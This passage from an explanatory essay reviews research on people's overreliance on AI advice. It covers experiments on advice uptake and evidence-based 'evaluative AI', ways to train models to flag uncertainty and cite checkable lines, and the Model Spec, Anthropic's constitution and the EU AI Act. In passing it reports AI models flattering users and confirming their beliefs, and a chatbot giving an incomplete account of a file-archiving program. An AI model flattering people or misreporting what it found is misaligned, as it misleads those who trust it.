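If people tend to accept a recommendation without weighing the reasons, an AI could give them the reasons and leave the conclusion to them. Bo and colleagues' third change was a mild version of this. In the jar task, people had to finish the last step of a calculation to find the suggested number. The share who moved their estimate towards the advice at all fell from 91% to 67% when the advice was better than their own estimate, and from 85% to 57% when it was not. The extra work seems to have made people less likely to use the advice but no better at telling good advice from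 bad, since d′ was about 0.3 both with and without the extra step.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested a proposal that goes further than the two-sided explanations in the exam study, which came with an answer. Under this proposal, an AI should offer evidence for and against each possibility, let people choose what to look at, and make no recommendation. The 375 participants, all in Germany, saw 20 facts, such as age, education and working hours, about each of four people. They estimated the chance that each person earned more than the median income, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy.

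Because there was no recommendation to accept or reject, the experiment measured only how accurate the estimates were. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth, so lower scores are better. An estimate of 70% for a person who does earn more than the median scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Help from the AI | Average Brier score |
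|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence shown automatically | 0.185 |
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence on request, no recommendation | 0.230 |

The proposed design performed worst, but the differences were not significant (p = .154). The AI's own score was 0.178, only slightly better than that of people without help, so even excellent use of its evidence might not have improved the estimates much. Kornowicz also describes a house-price experiment by Le and colleagues in which a similar design did improve decisions. That design showed some of the evidence without requiring a click.

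Only 62.6% of the people who had to ask for the evidence opened it in every round, even though there were only four rounds and money was at stake. Evidence also did not make people think more about the material. When participants described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned roughly three facts about the person on average, while those with any form of AI help mentioned two or fewer.

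### Changing what the model says

These experiments mostly changed how researchers presented an AI's output, but developers can also train a model to write differently. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models to flag uncertain answers. Current incentives discourage this, because the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance. Like the certainty score, such phrases help only if they appear mainly where the model is likely to be wrong.

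A model can also separate what the material states from its own inferences, and point to the passage or line to check. The chatbot that told the office manager the program archives her old files could instead have told her which line copies each file and which line deletes the original. It could have added that it found no step confirming that the copy worked, and that it was assuming the archive had enough space. She still couldn't have read the code, but a colleague could have checked two lines in a minute instead of reading the whole program. In terms of the cost-benefit account, the reply would have made checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

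The fact-checking experiment gives this idea some indirect support. Its explanations quoted the evidence, and people did not follow significantly more wrong verdicts with the explanations than without them. Some participants said the explanations had helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. But none of these experiments compared replies that separate statements from inferences with replies that mix them. Pointing to a line also helps people check only what the reply mentions. If the chatbot had not mentioned that the check was missing, two accurate line numbers would have made its account look more reliable than it was.

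Avoiding flattery matters most when people bring their own belief to the conversation, as Allan Brooks did. Training a model on human ratings can encourage flattery, as the approval ratings from Claude's users suggested. A model that disagrees when it has reason to would give people something closer to a second opinion. It also shouldn't disagree for the sake of it, since talking someone out of a true belief does as much harm as confirming a false one.

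### What companies and the law ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written such aims into the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, which include human agency as well as honesty and transparency. A version from a year earlier already said that models should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says Claude should express no more confidence than it has, avoid flattery and support independent thinking. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said they want to learn should get a different kind of help.

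This standard is sensible because it doesn't treat all reliance as a fault, but it is hard to apply. A model seldom has enough information to predict what a person would endorse on reflection, and the office manager would have endorsed relying on the chatbot until she lost a file. Neither document reports a test of whether its principles change what users believe or do. Such a test would randomly assign people to a model trained on the principles or one trained without them, then count how many right and wrong answers each group accepted.

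The EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. This requirement is now due to apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Awareness alone may achieve little, since the students in Skitka's study knew that their automated aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions.
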